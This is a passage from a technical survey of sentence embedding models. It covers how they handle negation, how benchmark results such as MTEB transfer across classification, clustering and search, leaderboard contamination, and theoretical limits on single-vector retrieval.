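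Newer encoders are only part of the explanation. Both studies include a multilingual version of MPNet trained on paraphrases. In the Reddit test, its score was 0.73 for negations, 0.75 for antonyms and 0.95 for synonyms. In ALEE, on FLORES-200, it detected 81 per cent of negations and 76 per cent of antonyms. Negation had the strongest effect in both studies, so they agree on this encoder. ALEE does not include the all-* models, whose scores barely changed with negation.

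Larger recent models did not do best either. Qwen3-Embedding with 8 billion parameters ranked sixth overall, behind the older and much smaller LaBSE. LaBSE was trained to match translations, with hard negatives, and ALEE tests almost exactly that. The Qwen3 models and the top-ranked version of E5 also had help from Michail and colleagues' instructions, which were to represent every detail of the text and to avoid matching hard negatives.

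Accuracy fell for longer texts, by an average of 16 per cent from BOUQuET's single sentences to its paragraphs. The foil changes only one sentence, and the rest of the paragraph dilutes the change, so an encoder that detects a negation in a single sentence may miss it in a document.

### When a high score is correct

A high score for a sentence and its negation can be correct. Both have the same topic, and someone who searches for "Is this mushroom safe to eat?" needs to see a page that warns against it as well as one that recommends it. Training pairs define what counts as similar, so an encoder trained on questions and answers should place the two close together. Chiang and colleagues give their sentence pairs no target scores because a negation counts as different for paraphrase detection but may count as similar for search.

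This defence doesn't cover every case. Someone who wants to fly from Berlin to Amsterdam doesn't want flights from Amsterdam to Berlin, and someone who asks for all of an actor's films except one doesn't want that film listed first. The defence also doesn't justify the effect of misspellings, which should matter less than a negation for both search and paraphrase detection. Larger models can reduce that effect. In one family of search encoders, the score for misspelled sentences rose from 0.84 in the smallest model to 0.90 in the largest, while the score for synonyms hardly changed.

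If a statement and its negation are close enough for a search to find both, a user can't also use the same cosine score to test whether two statements agree.

### Training encoders to notice negation

Truong and colleagues fine-tuned all-mpnet-base-v2 using hedged sentences as positives and negated ones as hard negatives. This lowered the cosine between "Global warming is real" and its denial, and raised the cosine with "There is no doubt that global warming is real" from 0.78 to 0.85. The table shows the effects of this change, including its drawbacks, on tests of negation and on MTEB, a widely used collection of benchmarks for embeddings. Higher is better for all figures.

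| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| NevIR: queries that differ in a negation | 8.1 | 40.6 |
| ExcluIR: queries that exclude something | 69.3 | 73.1 |
| CANNOT: similarity of pairs with negations | 34.9 | 55.7 |
| M3: altered medical statements | 16.2 | 47.3 |
| MTEB classification | 65.1 | 69.7 |
| MTEB sentence similarity | 80.3 | 77.5 |
| MTEB clustering | 43.7 | 36.9 |
| MTEB average, 56 datasets | 58.8 | 57.1 |

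The repaired encoder handles negation much better, and its MTEB average falls by less than two points. Its clustering score falls by nearly seven points, similar to the loss in search reported earlier, but better classification scores partly offset this in the average. Truong and colleagues found that much of the improvement in classification was on sentiment tasks, where the meaning depends heavily on negation and hedging. The repaired encoder is clearly worse for grouping documents by topic.

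They also trained the model on each kind of data separately and tested it on a smaller set of general tasks. Negation data alone gave the highest average on the negation tests, 55.6, compared with 54.2 for the combination and 32.1 for the original model. On the general tasks, the combination did slightly better than negation data alone (57.3 against 56.3), and hedging data alone scored about the same as the original model (61.0 against 60.7). The hedged sentences seem to limit the loss on general tasks more than they help with negation, perhaps by giving the model examples of changed wording that should not lower the score much.

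Petcu and colleagues found a much larger loss in ordinary search with a search encoder built on MPNet. They trained it on about 1,900 examples from NevIR and measured ordinary search on MS MARCO by mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the position of the first relevant result. After one pass through the data, the encoder got 12 per cent of the NevIR pairs right and scored 0.35 on MS MARCO. After 20 passes, it got 52 per cent right but scored 0.06 on MS MARCO, so it was almost useless for ordinary search. Repeating a small, specialised dataset 20 times probably made the loss worse, but the MS MARCO score fell even faster when they added their more varied examples.

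Mistral-7B, a language model that they used to rank documents, did not have this problem when they trained it on the same NevIR data. It improved from 70 to 78 per cent on NevIR and from 0.53 to 0.60 on MS MARCO. Mistral-7B is much larger and also uses a different method, so the comparison doesn't prove that the single vector causes the problem. The result is consistent with Deng's experiment, in which bi-encoders that learned to separate near-identical sentences got worse at matching human similarity ratings.

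Jina AI tried to improve the handling of word order and negation with five minutes of training on about 11,000 examples. In its older encoder, the cosine for the sentences about coffee and tea fell from 0.95 to 0.88, and the cosine for "He is standing by the table" and "He is standing far from the table" fell from 0.91 to 0.45. The second pair probably changed much more because most of the training examples concerned negation. Lower cosines for altered sentences are useful only if those for true paraphrases stay high, and the published averages cover only the altered sentences.

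Users can also leave the encoder unchanged and check its closest matches with a cross-encoder. The encoder still finds candidates by topical similarity, and the cross-encoder checks for differences in negation and roles. The choice of cross-encoder matters, though. In tests by Petcu and colleagues, the only one that did badly on negation had been trained on NLI, the same kind of data that made separate encoders more sensitive to negation.

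## Reuse for classification, clustering and other notions of similarity

Reimers and Gurevych say they did not design Sentence-BERT's embeddings for transfer learning, the reuse of a trained model on a new kind of task. They recommend fine-tuning BERT itself for a new task because this updates every layer. A classifier trained on stored embeddings can only use what the vectors already contain. People still reuse the embeddings because one stored vector per text can serve any number of tasks. The results are often good, but they depend heavily on how close the new task is to the training data.

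### Sentiment and question types

Results on the seven SentEval tasks show this dependence. The table gives the percentage accuracy of a logistic regression classifier trained on each encoder's vectors.

| What the classifier predicts | InferSent | Universal Sentence Encoder | Sentence-BERT, base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film review snippets | 81.57 | 80.09 | 83.64 |
| Sentiment of product reviews | 86.54 | 85.19 | 89.43 |
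| Sentiment in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank | 84.18 | 86.38 | 88.96 |
| Whether a sentence about a film is subjective | 92.50 | 93.98 | 94.39 |
| Opinion expressed in phrases from news | 90.38 | 86.70 | 89.86 |
| Type of question | 88.2 | 93.2 | 89.6 |
| Whether two news sentences are paraphrases | 75.77 | 70.14 | 76.00 |
| Average | 85.59 | 85.10 | 87.41 |

Sentence-BERT does especially well on the three sentiment tasks, and its NLI training is a likely reason. The NLI classifier has to distinguish contradictions from entailments, and many contradictions differ from the original sentence by an antonym or a negation. Such words also determine whether a review is favourable. Sentence-BERT's lead over the other two encoders is weak evidence for this explanation, because both were also trained on NLI data. BERT's averaged vectors without fine-tuning scored three to five points lower than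 Sentence-BERT on the same tasks, which is better evidence.

Question-type classification, which involves recognising what sort of answer a question calls for, such as a person or a number, is the clear exception. Reimers and Gurevych attribute the Universal Sentence Encoder's lead to the question-and-answer pages in its training data. This is probably only part of the explanation, because averaged BERT vectors scored 92.8 without any such training. NLI fine-tuning seems to have weakened information that BERT already had. SNLI's picture captions are rarely questions, so the training did little to preserve the differences between question types.

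### Arguments that give the same reasons

Cosine similarity can't reweight the coordinates for a task, as a classifier can, so a user who needs a different notion of similarity has to change the encoder. Reimers and Gurevych tried this on 6,000 pairs of arguments from online debates about gun control, gay marriage and the death penalty. Annotators rated each pair from 0 ("different topic") to 5 ("completely equivalent"), and two arguments counted as similar only if they made similar claims for similar reasons. For example, "Ban guns, because children find them" and "Ban guns, because burglars steal them" would not count as similar, because they make the same claim for different reasons.

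The table shows the Spearman correlation (× 100) between each method's scores and these ratings. Tf-idf is a vector of word counts that gives rare words more weight.

| Method | Trained on argument pairs from | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| InferSent | none | 26.63 |
| GloVe, average of words | none | 34.00 |
| Tf-idf | none | 42.95 |
| Sentence-BERT, base | the same three topics | 74.13 |
| BERT cross-encoder, base | the same three topics | 74.84 |
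| Sentence-BERT, base | the other two topics | 50.65 |
| BERT cross-encoder, base | the other two topics | 57.23 |

InferSent beat averaged GloVe vectors on the STS tests but did worse than both GloVe and tf-idf on arguments, so a good STS score did not predict good performance on argument similarity. Fine-tuning on rated arguments fixed the problem when the test arguments covered the same topics as the training arguments, and Sentence-BERT then scored within a point of the cross-encoder.

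On an unseen topic, the cross-encoder lost 18 points and Sentence-BERT lost 23, which left Sentence-BERT only about eight points above tf-idf. It had apparently learned more about which reasons go together in the debates it had seen than about what makes two reasons alike in general. The larger models show a similar gap (53.10 for Sentence-BERT against 60.34 for the cross-encoder). Reimers and Gurevych suggest that an encoder would need to train on more than two topics to learn this notion of similarity as well as a cross-encoder does.

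No number of labels can teach a fixed-length vector every notion of similarity. *Provable Accuracy Collapse in Embedding-Based Representations under Dimensionality Mismatch* (Arvanitakis, Chatziafratis and Luo, 2026) proves this using comparisons of the form "item i is closer to j than to k". For any number of dimensions D from 240 upwards, there are sets of comparisons that some arrangement of points in D dimensions satisfies completely, but no arrangement in cD dimensions, where c is a constant below 1, satisfies much more than half of them. Random points on a line also satisfy about half.

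The proof uses random comparisons. The number that n points in d dimensions can fit is roughly proportional to d × n, and with many more than that, even the best arrangement gets about half right. Human judgements of similarity follow from features of the texts, so they should need far fewer dimensions than random comparisons do. Arvanitakis and colleagues themselves cite experiments with six text encoders and 26 tasks in which removing a random half of the coordinates reduced performance by less than 10 per cent. The usual obstacle to a new notion of similarity is more likely to be the training data than the length of the vector.

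### One encoder, many tasks

Until 2022, researchers tested most sentence encoders on STS and classification only. Muennighoff, Tazi and colleagues (2022), in *MTEB*, assembled 58 datasets in 112 languages to find out whether the results carry over to other uses. MTEB stands for Massive Text Embedding Benchmark. Its eight types of task use the same embeddings in different ways:

| Task | Use of the embeddings | Main score |
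|---|---|---|
| Classification | train logistic regression on labelled texts | accuracy |
| Clustering | group the texts with k-means | V-measure |
| Pair classification, such as duplicates | order the pairs by cosine | average precision |
| Reranking | sort a short list by cosine with a query | mean average precision |
| Retrieval | rank a whole collection by cosine with a query | nDCG@10 |
| STS | compute the cosine of each pair | Spearman correlation |
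| Bitext mining | find each sentence's translation by cosine | F1 |
| Summarisation | take a machine summary's highest cosine with any human one | Spearman correlation |

Only classification involves training on labels. No encoder was best at every task in these averages over the English datasets. SGPT is a family of encoders built on GPT-style decoders.

| Encoder | Classification | Clustering | Retrieval | STS |
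|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, average of words | 57.3 | 27.7 | 21.6 | 61.9 |
| BERT, average of tokens | 61.7 | 30.1 | 10.6 | 54.4 |
| SimCSE, unlabelled sentences | 62.5 | 29.0 | 20.3 | 74.3 |
| SimCSE, NLI | 67.3 | 33.4 | 21.8 | 79.1 |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 65.1 | 43.7 | 43.8 | 80.3 |
| SGPT-5.8B, NLI | 70.1 | 37.0 | 32.3 | 80.5 |
| SGPT-5.8B, MS MARCO | 68.1 | 40.4 | 50.3 | 78.1 |
| Sentence-T5-XXL | 73.4 | 43.7 | 42.2 | 82.6 |

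SimCSE trained on NLI scores higher on STS than the SGPT encoder trained on search data, but less than half as high on retrieval, where it is no better than averaged GloVe vectors. The two SGPT encoders are the cleanest comparison because they have the same size and design but different training pairs. The one trained on NLI data scores two points higher on both STS and classification, but three points lower on clustering and 18 lower on retrieval. Muennighoff and colleagues point out that retrieval compares two different kinds of text, queries and documents, while STS compares texts of the same kind. Baidya (2026), in *Choosing a Text Embedding Model*, also found that LaBSE and a multilingual MPNet, both trained for similarity, did much worse at search than one would expect from their similarity scores.

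Classification depends less than semantic similarity on how the encoder was trained. Unlabelled SimCSE training raised BERT's STS score by 20 points but its classification score by less than one, because it changed the cosines between embeddings far more than the information available to a classifier. Averaged BERT vectors score higher than GloVe on classification, as they do on SentEval, but only half as high on retrieval.

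In *MMTEB*, Enevoldsen, Chung and colleagues (2025) expanded the collection to more than 500 tasks and over 250 languages. Running all of them would be slow, so they looked for tasks whose results could be predicted from the others. They left out one encoder, fitted a linear regression to the scores of the rest, and predicted the missing encoder's score on each task. They then dropped the most predictable task and repeated the procedure. This and other checks cut the English benchmark from 56 tasks to 41, so some tasks were redundant, but not enough for a handful to stand in for the rest.

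Their results also show how much describing the task can help. The encoder multilingual-e5-large scored 42.9 on clustering, while the version trained to follow instructions scored 51.5. On STS the gain was smaller, from 73.5 to 76.8. Both scores rose even though many of the instructions only described the general type of task. The language a model is trained for matters more. On a benchmark of Indian languages, all-mpnet-base-v2, an English model, averaged 33.6, while the instruction-trained E5 model averaged 70.2.

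### The standings in 2026

The public MTEB leaderboard orders multilingual encoders by Borda count, a voting method in which an encoder earns more points the higher it ranks on each task. This favours encoders that perform consistently well across tasks. The order can differ from a ranking by average score. In the 2025 results, a multilingual MPNet ranked above the small E5 model although its average was lower (52.0 against 55.5).

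The top-ranked encoders are now built on language models with several billion parameters. NVIDIA's llama-embed-nemotron-8b led the multilingual MTEB leaderboard on 21 October 2025 with an average score of 69.46, according to the company's post *Llama‑Embed‑Nemotron‑8B Text Embedding Model Ranks First on Multilingual MTEB Leaderboard*. *Bekko Embedding*, a community article published on Hugging Face in July 2026, lists a successor, Nemotron-3-Embed-8B, among the strongest models, along with Qwen3-Embedding-8B and pplx-embed-v1-4b.

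Small encoders are not far behind. Jina AI's *jina-embeddings-v5-text-small* (2026) reports an average of 67.7 on the multilingual benchmark for a model with 677 million parameters, about a twelfth of the size of NVIDIA's. In October 2026 Google released EmbeddingGemma 2, which uses 271 million parameters for text and also accepts images, audio and video. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (Schechter Vera, Dua et al., 2026) reports that the model improves on its larger predecessor on multilingual text and code. It still averages its token vectors, as Sentence-BERT does. Its training drops the extra weight that the first version gave to hard negatives, because that weighting amplified the effect of badly matched pairs. A new penalty instead steers the cosines of matching pairs and hard negatives towards consistent levels, for tasks that apply a fixed threshold.

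The newest encoders still rank differently on different tasks, so a low STS score doesn't rule out an encoder for classification or clustering. In *The Embedder's Dilemma*, El Assadi, Muennighoff and Lee (2026) tested 26 of them on 37 reduced MTEB tasks. Octen-8B had the highest average score, 77.2. Of the ten best encoders, Salesforce's SFR-2 had the lowest STS score (77.9) but the highest scores for both classification (90.8) and clustering (66.7).

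### Training on the test's own sources

A high position on the leaderboard may also reflect training on similar data. In 2022, the MPNet and MiniLM encoders did far better than much larger ones on a test of related scientific papers, probably because their training data included parts of that test. Muennighoff and colleagues did not correct for such overlap because they expected it to average out over many datasets.

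This expectation looks too optimistic. Enevoldsen and colleagues left MS MARCO and Natural Questions, two datasets that developers often use for training, out of the new English benchmark. The all-* models, which had trained on both, did worse on it than on the old one, although other tasks had changed as well. Chung, Kerboua and colleagues (2025), in *Maintaining MTEB*, found that the top-ranked models on the old English benchmark had reached their scores by training on its tasks. The leaderboard now shows a zero-shot score for each model,

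z = 1 − n_train / n_total

where n_train is the number of benchmark datasets whose training data the model has used and n_total is the number of datasets in the benchmark. On a benchmark of 41 datasets, a model that trained on two of them gets 95 per cent, which is the figure for E5-Mistral.

The leaderboard at first hid models that scored below 100 per cent on this measure but kept those whose developers had not disclosed their training data, which penalised disclosure. It now shows both groups with their scores. The measure is still coarse, because it counts datasets but does not account for how much data the model saw or how similar its other training texts were to the benchmark. It also may not cover distillation, in which a small encoder learns to reproduce a larger one's vectors. The Jina and Google models above both learned partly in this way, and a larger model trained on benchmark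 data could pass on some of its advantage.

A stricter test is to remove the overlapping texts. Hugging Face's *mDenseOn with the mLateOn* reports that the company LightOn removed everything in a set of search benchmarks that overlapped with its own training data, then ranked the models again. Nearly every single-vector encoder fell, while models that keep one vector per token held their places or rose. LightOn's leading model keeps one vector per token, so the company had an interest in the outcome, but filtering against only its own training data should have put its models at a disadvantage.

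### Clusters and topics

Clustering depends entirely on the distances between embeddings, because there are no labels to learn weights from. K-means starts with k provisional centres, assigns each text to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its texts, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. For vectors of length 1, the nearest text by distance is also the nearest by cosine, so any property that barely affects the cosine will barely affect the clusters. If reviews of hotels and phones are grouped into two clusters, the clusters will probably separate hotels from phones rather than praise from complaints, even if a classifier trained on the same vectors could detect sentiment reliably.

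MTEB scores the result by V-measure, which combines two quantities. Homogeneity is high when each cluster contains texts with only one label, and completeness is high when all texts with one label are in the same cluster:

V = 2 × homogeneity × completeness / (homogeneity + completeness)

Homogeneity and completeness both measure how much uncertainty about one grouping disappears once the other is known. If four texts about sport and four about cooking are split into two clusters, each with three texts of one kind and one of the other, three quarters of the texts are in the right group, but the V-measure is only 0.19. If each text were its own cluster, homogeneity would be 1, completeness a third, and the V-measure would rise to 0.5. V-measures therefore look low even for useful clusters, and they are comparable only between results with a similar number of clusters. MTEB gives k-means the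 true number of labels, which nobody knows in advance for a new collection.

The benchmark's clustering results also mostly reflect subject matter. The texts include scientific papers and posts from Reddit and Stack Exchange, and the correct groups are their fields or forums. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that all-mpnet-base-v2 matched Sentence-T5-XXL, a model almost 50 times its size, because its training data was so varied. That data included Reddit posts, scientific papers and a large amount of Stack Exchange text, so some of the advantage may come from training on the same sources. Encoders trained only on NLI did worse, and Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that these encoders position texts inconsistently when the subject is missing from the NLI data.

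Topic modelling adds descriptions to the clusters. BERTopic, a widely used Python library for this purpose, first compresses the embeddings to a few dimensions and then looks for dense regions, which removes the need to choose the number of clusters and leaves scattered texts unassigned. It then joins the texts of each cluster and scores every word by

weight = f × log(1 + A / F)

where f is the word's count in the cluster, F its count in all clusters and A the average number of words per cluster. Suppose A is 1,000. If "refund" occurs 50 times in a cluster and 60 times overall, its weight is 144. If "the" occurs 60 times in the cluster and 600 times overall, its weight is only 59. The highest-scoring words become the topic's description.

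These descriptions come from word counts, not from the embeddings, so a convincing list of words doesn't prove that the encoder grouped the texts for that reason. Each text also gets only one topic by default. A long complaint about both delivery and price may end up in either group or in neither, because its embedding blends the two.

### Classification from a few examples

When cosine similarity doesn't reflect the distinction of interest, a small classifier trained on labelled examples can still learn it. For two classes, logistic regression on a 768-dimensional embedding learns only 769 values, which takes seconds on an ordinary computer. The stored embeddings stay the same, so one collection can support separate classifiers for sentiment, urgency and subject.

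With only a dozen or so examples, 769 values are still too many to determine reliably. SetFit, which researchers at Hugging Face, Intel and Reimers and Gurevych's laboratory introduced in 2022, makes better use of the examples by fine-tuning the encoder first. It pairs the labelled texts and trains the encoder to move the vectors of texts in the same class closer together and those of texts in different classes further apart. Eight examples in each of two classes make 120 pairs, 56 within a class and 64 across classes. SetFit then embeds the examples again and trains a logistic regression classifier on the new vectors. Its developers reported that, on product reviews, SetFit with eight examples per class was competitive with the large version of RoBERTa fine-tuned on about 3,000 examples.

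Like the fine-tuning on arguments, SetFit replaces the encoder's notion of similarity. After SetFit training, two texts are similar if they belong to the same class. This usually makes classification easier, but each task then needs its own copy of the encoder and its own vectors.

### Fine-tuned and prompted alternatives

When labels are plentiful, evidence still supports Reimers and Gurevych's advice to fine-tune a whole network. El Assadi and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which fine-tuned encoders outperformed prompted language models on every classification test, by margins from 5 to over 75 points. They also cite a 2026 comparison in which fine-tuned models of BERT's size matched or exceeded GPT-4o at a tenth to a hundredth of the cost. Neither result shows that a classifier on frozen embeddings would do as well.

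El Assadi and colleagues did use frozen embeddings in their own experiment, which compared the 26 encoders with ten language models given instructions but no examples. Costs are for one run through all 37 tasks.

| Task | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Octen-8B (encoder) | Jina v5 nano (encoder) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 64.5 | 49.0 | 56.0 | 47.4 |
| Classification | 85.2 | 82.9 | 90.1 | 89.6 |
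| Clustering | 66.6 | 21.7 | 65.1 | 60.4 |
| Pair classification | 83.2 | 83.7 | 86.1 | 85.0 |
| STS | 88.5 | 85.1 | 88.7 | 87.0 |
| Cost | $154 | $7 | $0.11 | $0.01 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the language models, averaged 77.6, not significantly different from Octen-8B's 77.2, but cost about 1,400 times as much. Its advantage was in retrieval, where it could process the whole collection only because the collections had 82 to 415 documents.

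The encoders lead in classification partly because their method gave each text the label of its nearest neighbours in a labelled training set, while the language models had no labelled examples. The comparison is useful to someone who already has labels, but it is weak evidence of which model distinguishes the categories better. For someone without labels, the language models' 85 per cent accuracy from an instruction alone is a strong result. In pair classification, the encoders also benefited from a threshold chosen on the test data.

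Clustering had no such asymmetry, since both kinds of model received the true number of clusters. The ten best encoders all scored between 60 and 67, while the language models ranged from 22 to 67. A language model has to keep track of every document in one long prompt, and the weaker ones evidently could not. For now, an encoder is the safer choice for large collections, but a language model can help by naming the clusters or labelling a sample to train a classifier.

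### Testing on a labelled sample

Because benchmark results carry over unevenly, a few hundred labelled texts from one's own collection are a better guide than a leaderboard. The sample has to be large enough to detect the differences that matter. With 200 test texts and an accuracy of 85 per cent, the margin of error is about plus or minus five percentage points, which is larger than the gap between many neighbouring models. Comparing two encoders on the same texts is more sensitive, because only the texts on which they disagree count. If they disagree on 20 texts and one encoder is right on 15 of them, a difference at least this large would occur about 4 per cent of the time if the encoders were equally accurate.

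How the sample is split matters as much as its size. The argument experiment gave scores of 74 on familiar topics and 51 on new ones, so someone who expects new topics, authors or products should hold out whole groups of them for testing. Any cosine threshold should come from the training part of the sample. A tf-idf classifier is a useful baseline because it is quick to build and run, and it shows how much of the task depends on vocabulary alone.

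Settings can also distort the comparison. Many encoders expect a prefix, such as "query:" or "passage:", and some expect a different one for each task. Chung and colleagues could not reproduce the BGE encoders' reported scores until they added support for prefixes.

The same labels can help to find the cause of a poor result. If logistic regression predicts the labels well from the embeddings but a text's nearest neighbours often have different labels, the vectors contain the information but it has little effect on cosine similarity. A trained classifier will then work where clustering won't, and SetFit or a task instruction may improve the distances. If logistic regression also fails despite a reasonable number of examples, another encoder or full fine-tuning is the better next step.

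## Search with one vector per document

A search engine has to find texts that answer a query, and these may look nothing like the query. For someone who types "how do I stop a tap dripping", a useful document might read "Turn off the water, unscrew the handle and replace the worn washer". A forum post that reads "My tap keeps dripping, any ideas?" means almost the same as the query but doesn't help. An encoder trained only to match sentences with the same meaning will tend to rank the forum post first. This is probably why the SGPT encoder trained on search data did much better at retrieval than the one trained on NLI.

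### Comparisons with keyword search

The usual baseline is BM25, a keyword formula from the 1990s. It adds up a contribution from each query word that occurs in the document:

contribution = rarity × f(k₁ + 1) / (f + k₁(1 − b + bL))

Here f is the number of times the word occurs in the document, L is the document's length divided by the average length, and k₁ and b are constants. Rarity is higher for words that few documents contain. With k₁ at 0.9, ten occurrences of a word in a document of average length count only 1.74 times as much as one. BM25 is fast and needs no training, but a search for "car" misses a document that mentions only "automobiles".

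Encoders can match such synonyms, but early ones were unreliable on unfamiliar kinds of text. BEIR, a set of search benchmarks from 2021, tests models on data unlike their training data, which is called zero-shot use. According to Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026) in *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, BEIR showed that early BERT-based encoders often did worse than BM25.

The best encoders are now well ahead. Velev (2026), in *A Systematic Multi-Domain Evaluation of Document Retrievers*, ran 33 search systems on seven benchmarks without tuning them for individual datasets. The table shows nDCG@10 on BEIR, mean reciprocal rank on MS MARCO, and the percentage of queries with a relevant document in the top five on LoTTE, a set of specialised questions.

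| System | What it stores per document | BEIR | MS MARCO | LoTTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | word counts | 42.7 | 0.185 | 47.7 |
| SimCSE | one vector | 24.4 | 0.067 | 27.0 |
| DPR | one vector | 25.1 | 0.106 | 27.9 |
| Contriever | one vector | 46.4 | 0.337 | 62.1 |
| Qwen3-Embedding, 0.6B | one vector | 52.9 | 0.309 | 68.9 |
| GTE-large | one vector | 58.7 | 0.361 | 79.4 |
| NV-Embed-v2 | one vector | 61.2 | 0.389 | 87.6 |
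| ColBERTv2 | one vector per token | 49.0 | 0.397 | 67.5 |
| SPLADE-v3 | weights for vocabulary items | 50.8 | 0.403 | 70.1 |

SimCSE was built for sentence similarity, so its low search scores are unsurprising. But DPR, an early encoder trained on questions paired with Wikipedia passages, scores barely higher, so training on search data is not enough if the data are too narrow.

NV-Embed-v2 beats BM25 by more than 18 points on BEIR, but LightOn's filtered rankings suggest that part of such leads may come from training on data that overlaps with the benchmark. NV-Embed-v2 is also slower. It took 159 milliseconds per query on BEIR, where GTE-large took 37, while BM25 averaged 28 across all the benchmarks.

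One system in the comparison, HyDE, directly addresses the difference between questions and answers. A language model writes an imaginary answer to the query, and Contriever then retrieves documents that resemble it. This raised Contriever's BEIR score from 46.4 to 49.8 but lowered its MS MARCO score from 0.337 to 0.302. Contriever may already match short web queries to passages so well that the errors in an invented answer outweigh its benefit.

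### Why some sets of results are out of reach

The positions of the document vectors limit which documents a query can return together as its top results. Suppose documents A, B, C and D have the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). No query can return A and C as its top two results. The scores of A and C always add up to 0, and so do those of B and D, so A and C can't both score higher than both B and D. If we add a third coordinate that is 0.1 for A and C and 0 for B and D, the query (0, 0, 1) returns A and C.

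Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, asked how many coordinates a large collection needs. They consider n documents and require that, for every possible set of k documents, some query returns exactly that set. All vectors have length 1, and each relevant document must score at least 2γ above every irrelevant one, where γ is called the margin. The number of dimensions d must then satisfy

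d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ)

where C(n, k) is the number of different sets of k documents. The proof counts how many query vectors fit into the space:

1. Take two different result sets, S and T. S contains some document i that T lacks, and T contains some document j that S lacks. The query for S must score i at least 2γ above j, and the query for T must score j at least 2γ above i.
2. If u_S and u_T are the query vectors and v_i and v_j the document vectors, adding these two requirements gives (u_S − u_T) · (v_i − v_j) ≥ 4γ. The difference v_i − v_j has length at most 2, so u_S and u_T must be at least 2γ apart.
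3. Balls of radius γ around all the query vectors therefore don't overlap, and they all lie inside one ball of radius 1 + γ.
4. In d dimensions, volume grows with the d-th power of the radius, so the large ball has room for at most ((1 + γ)/γ)^d small ones. Each of the C(n, k) sets needs its own small ball, and taking logarithms gives the bound.

A million documents form about 5 × 10¹¹ pairs (k = 2). For γ = 0.1, the bound is 26.9/2.4, or 11.2, so the embeddings need at least 12 dimensions. Ordinary embeddings have hundreds, so they satisfy this bound. The bound rises to 425 dimensions for sets of 100 documents and to 3,296 for sets of 1,000, which is more than most encoders have.

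These larger figures, 425 and 3,296, are less alarming than they look, because they are minimum dimensions for a margin that can't be reached with any number of dimensions. Bangachev and colleagues show that when every set of k documents must be retrievable, the largest possible margin is about 1/(2√k), however many dimensions there are. For k = 100 that is 0.05, so a margin of 0.1 is impossible.

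Their main result is that a number of dimensions proportional to k log(n/k) is necessary and sufficient for the best possible margin. For k = 2, this expression grows from 26 for a million documents to 40 for a billion, so a collection a thousand times larger needs only about one and a half times as many dimensions. To prove sufficiency, they start with a perfect arrangement in many dimensions and project it onto fewer. They then show that suitable query vectors still exist as long as the projection roughly preserves the lengths of certain averages of document vectors. The constants in this proof run into the thousands, so the result explains why retrieval scales well, but a developer can't use it to determine whether 768 dimensions are enough.

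Without a minimum margin, 2k + 1 dimensions are enough for any number of documents, so five are enough for pairs. The first version of the paper by Weller and colleagues had no margin requirement. They added one because earlier mathematical work had shown that, without it, the required dimension depends only on k. The five-dimensional solution is useless in practice because, for a million documents, the construction guarantees a margin of only about 4 × 10⁻²⁶, while the 32-bit numbers in a typical index are accurate to about seven digits.

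Whatever their precision, vectors of 768 numbers can't make every set of 400 documents retrievable once the collection has more than about 1,200. But users search for only a tiny, orderly fraction of those sets.

### A simple task that encoders fail

Weller and colleagues also built a test, LIMIT, to show that the problem arises with simple language. It has 50,000 short profiles of invented people, each listing fewer than 50 things the person likes. The 1,000 queries have the form "Who likes Hawaiian pizza?", and each has two correct profiles. All the correct profiles come from the same 46, which can form 1,035 pairs, so the queries cover nearly every possible pair.

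The table shows recall, the percentage of correct profiles that the system finds. Recall@100 counts the top 100 results and recall@2 only the top two. The last column is for a version with just the 46 core profiles, where guessing would give about 4 per cent.

| System | Numbers per vector | Recall@100, all profiles | Recall@2, 46 profiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promptriever | 4,096 | 18.9 | 54.3 |
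| GritLM | 4,096 | 12.9 | 38.4 |
| Gemini Embedding | 3,072 | 10.0 | 33.7 |
| E5-Mistral | 4,096 | 8.3 | 29.5 |
| Qwen3-Embedding | 4,096 | 4.8 | 19.0 |
| Snowflake Arctic | 1,024 | 3.3 | 19.4 |
| GTE-ModernColBERT | 128 per token | 54.8 | 83.5 |
| BM25 | – | 93.6 | 97.8 |

These were leading encoders in 2025, and most users would expect them to find a person who likes Hawaiian pizza. BM25 does well because the correct profiles contain the exact words of the query. When Weller and colleagues replaced the things people liked with synonyms (such as "spectacles" for "glasses") in the small version, BM25's score fell by more than 89 per cent, to below those of most of the encoders, while Qwen3-Embedding's fell by 39 per cent.

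LIMIT's queries also share relevant documents to an unusual degree. A measure of this overlap is 28.5 for LIMIT and below 0.6 for four ordinary search datasets. Good results on BEIR did not predict good results on LIMIT.

### Why they fail

The encoders' vectors are long enough for this task. Weller and colleagues themselves placed vectors freely, without any text or encoder, and adjusted them until every pair was retrievable. For 46 documents, 12 dimensions were enough. The encoders in the table have at least 1,024. Three other results also count against vector length as the explanation:

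- Promptriever and Qwen3-Embedding both produce 4,096 numbers, but on the small version their recall@2 is 54.3 and 19.0.
- Going from 1,024 to 4,096 numbers raised Qwen3-Embedding's recall@2 on the small version only from 17.8 to 19.0.
- An encoder with only 32 numbers per vector reached a recall@2 of 85.5 per cent on the full collection after training on the test queries themselves.

When the same encoder was trained on similar queries about other things, it learned almost nothing that transferred to the test queries. Its recall@10 on them reached only 2.8 per cent, even with 1,024 numbers per vector. Weller and colleagues reasonably conclude that unfamiliar data can't explain the failure, but the result suggests that the encoder had difficulty learning a general rule, not that its vectors were too small.

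Dilution probably plays a part. Suppose a profile's vector were the average of the vectors of 45 liked things, and two of those vectors typically had a cosine of 0.3. A query for one of the things would have a cosine of 0.56 with this profile and 0.53 with a profile that lacks it. Chance resemblances between the query and the other 44 things could easily outweigh a difference of 0.03, and 50,000 profiles give this many opportunities to happen.

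Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, separated the two explanations more directly. They kept the document vectors fixed and used the correct answers to search for the best possible query vectors. With document vectors from DistilBERT, a small relative of BERT, the resulting query vectors ranked every correct LIMIT profile in the top two results. Across 20 search datasets, their recall was usually above 95 per cent.

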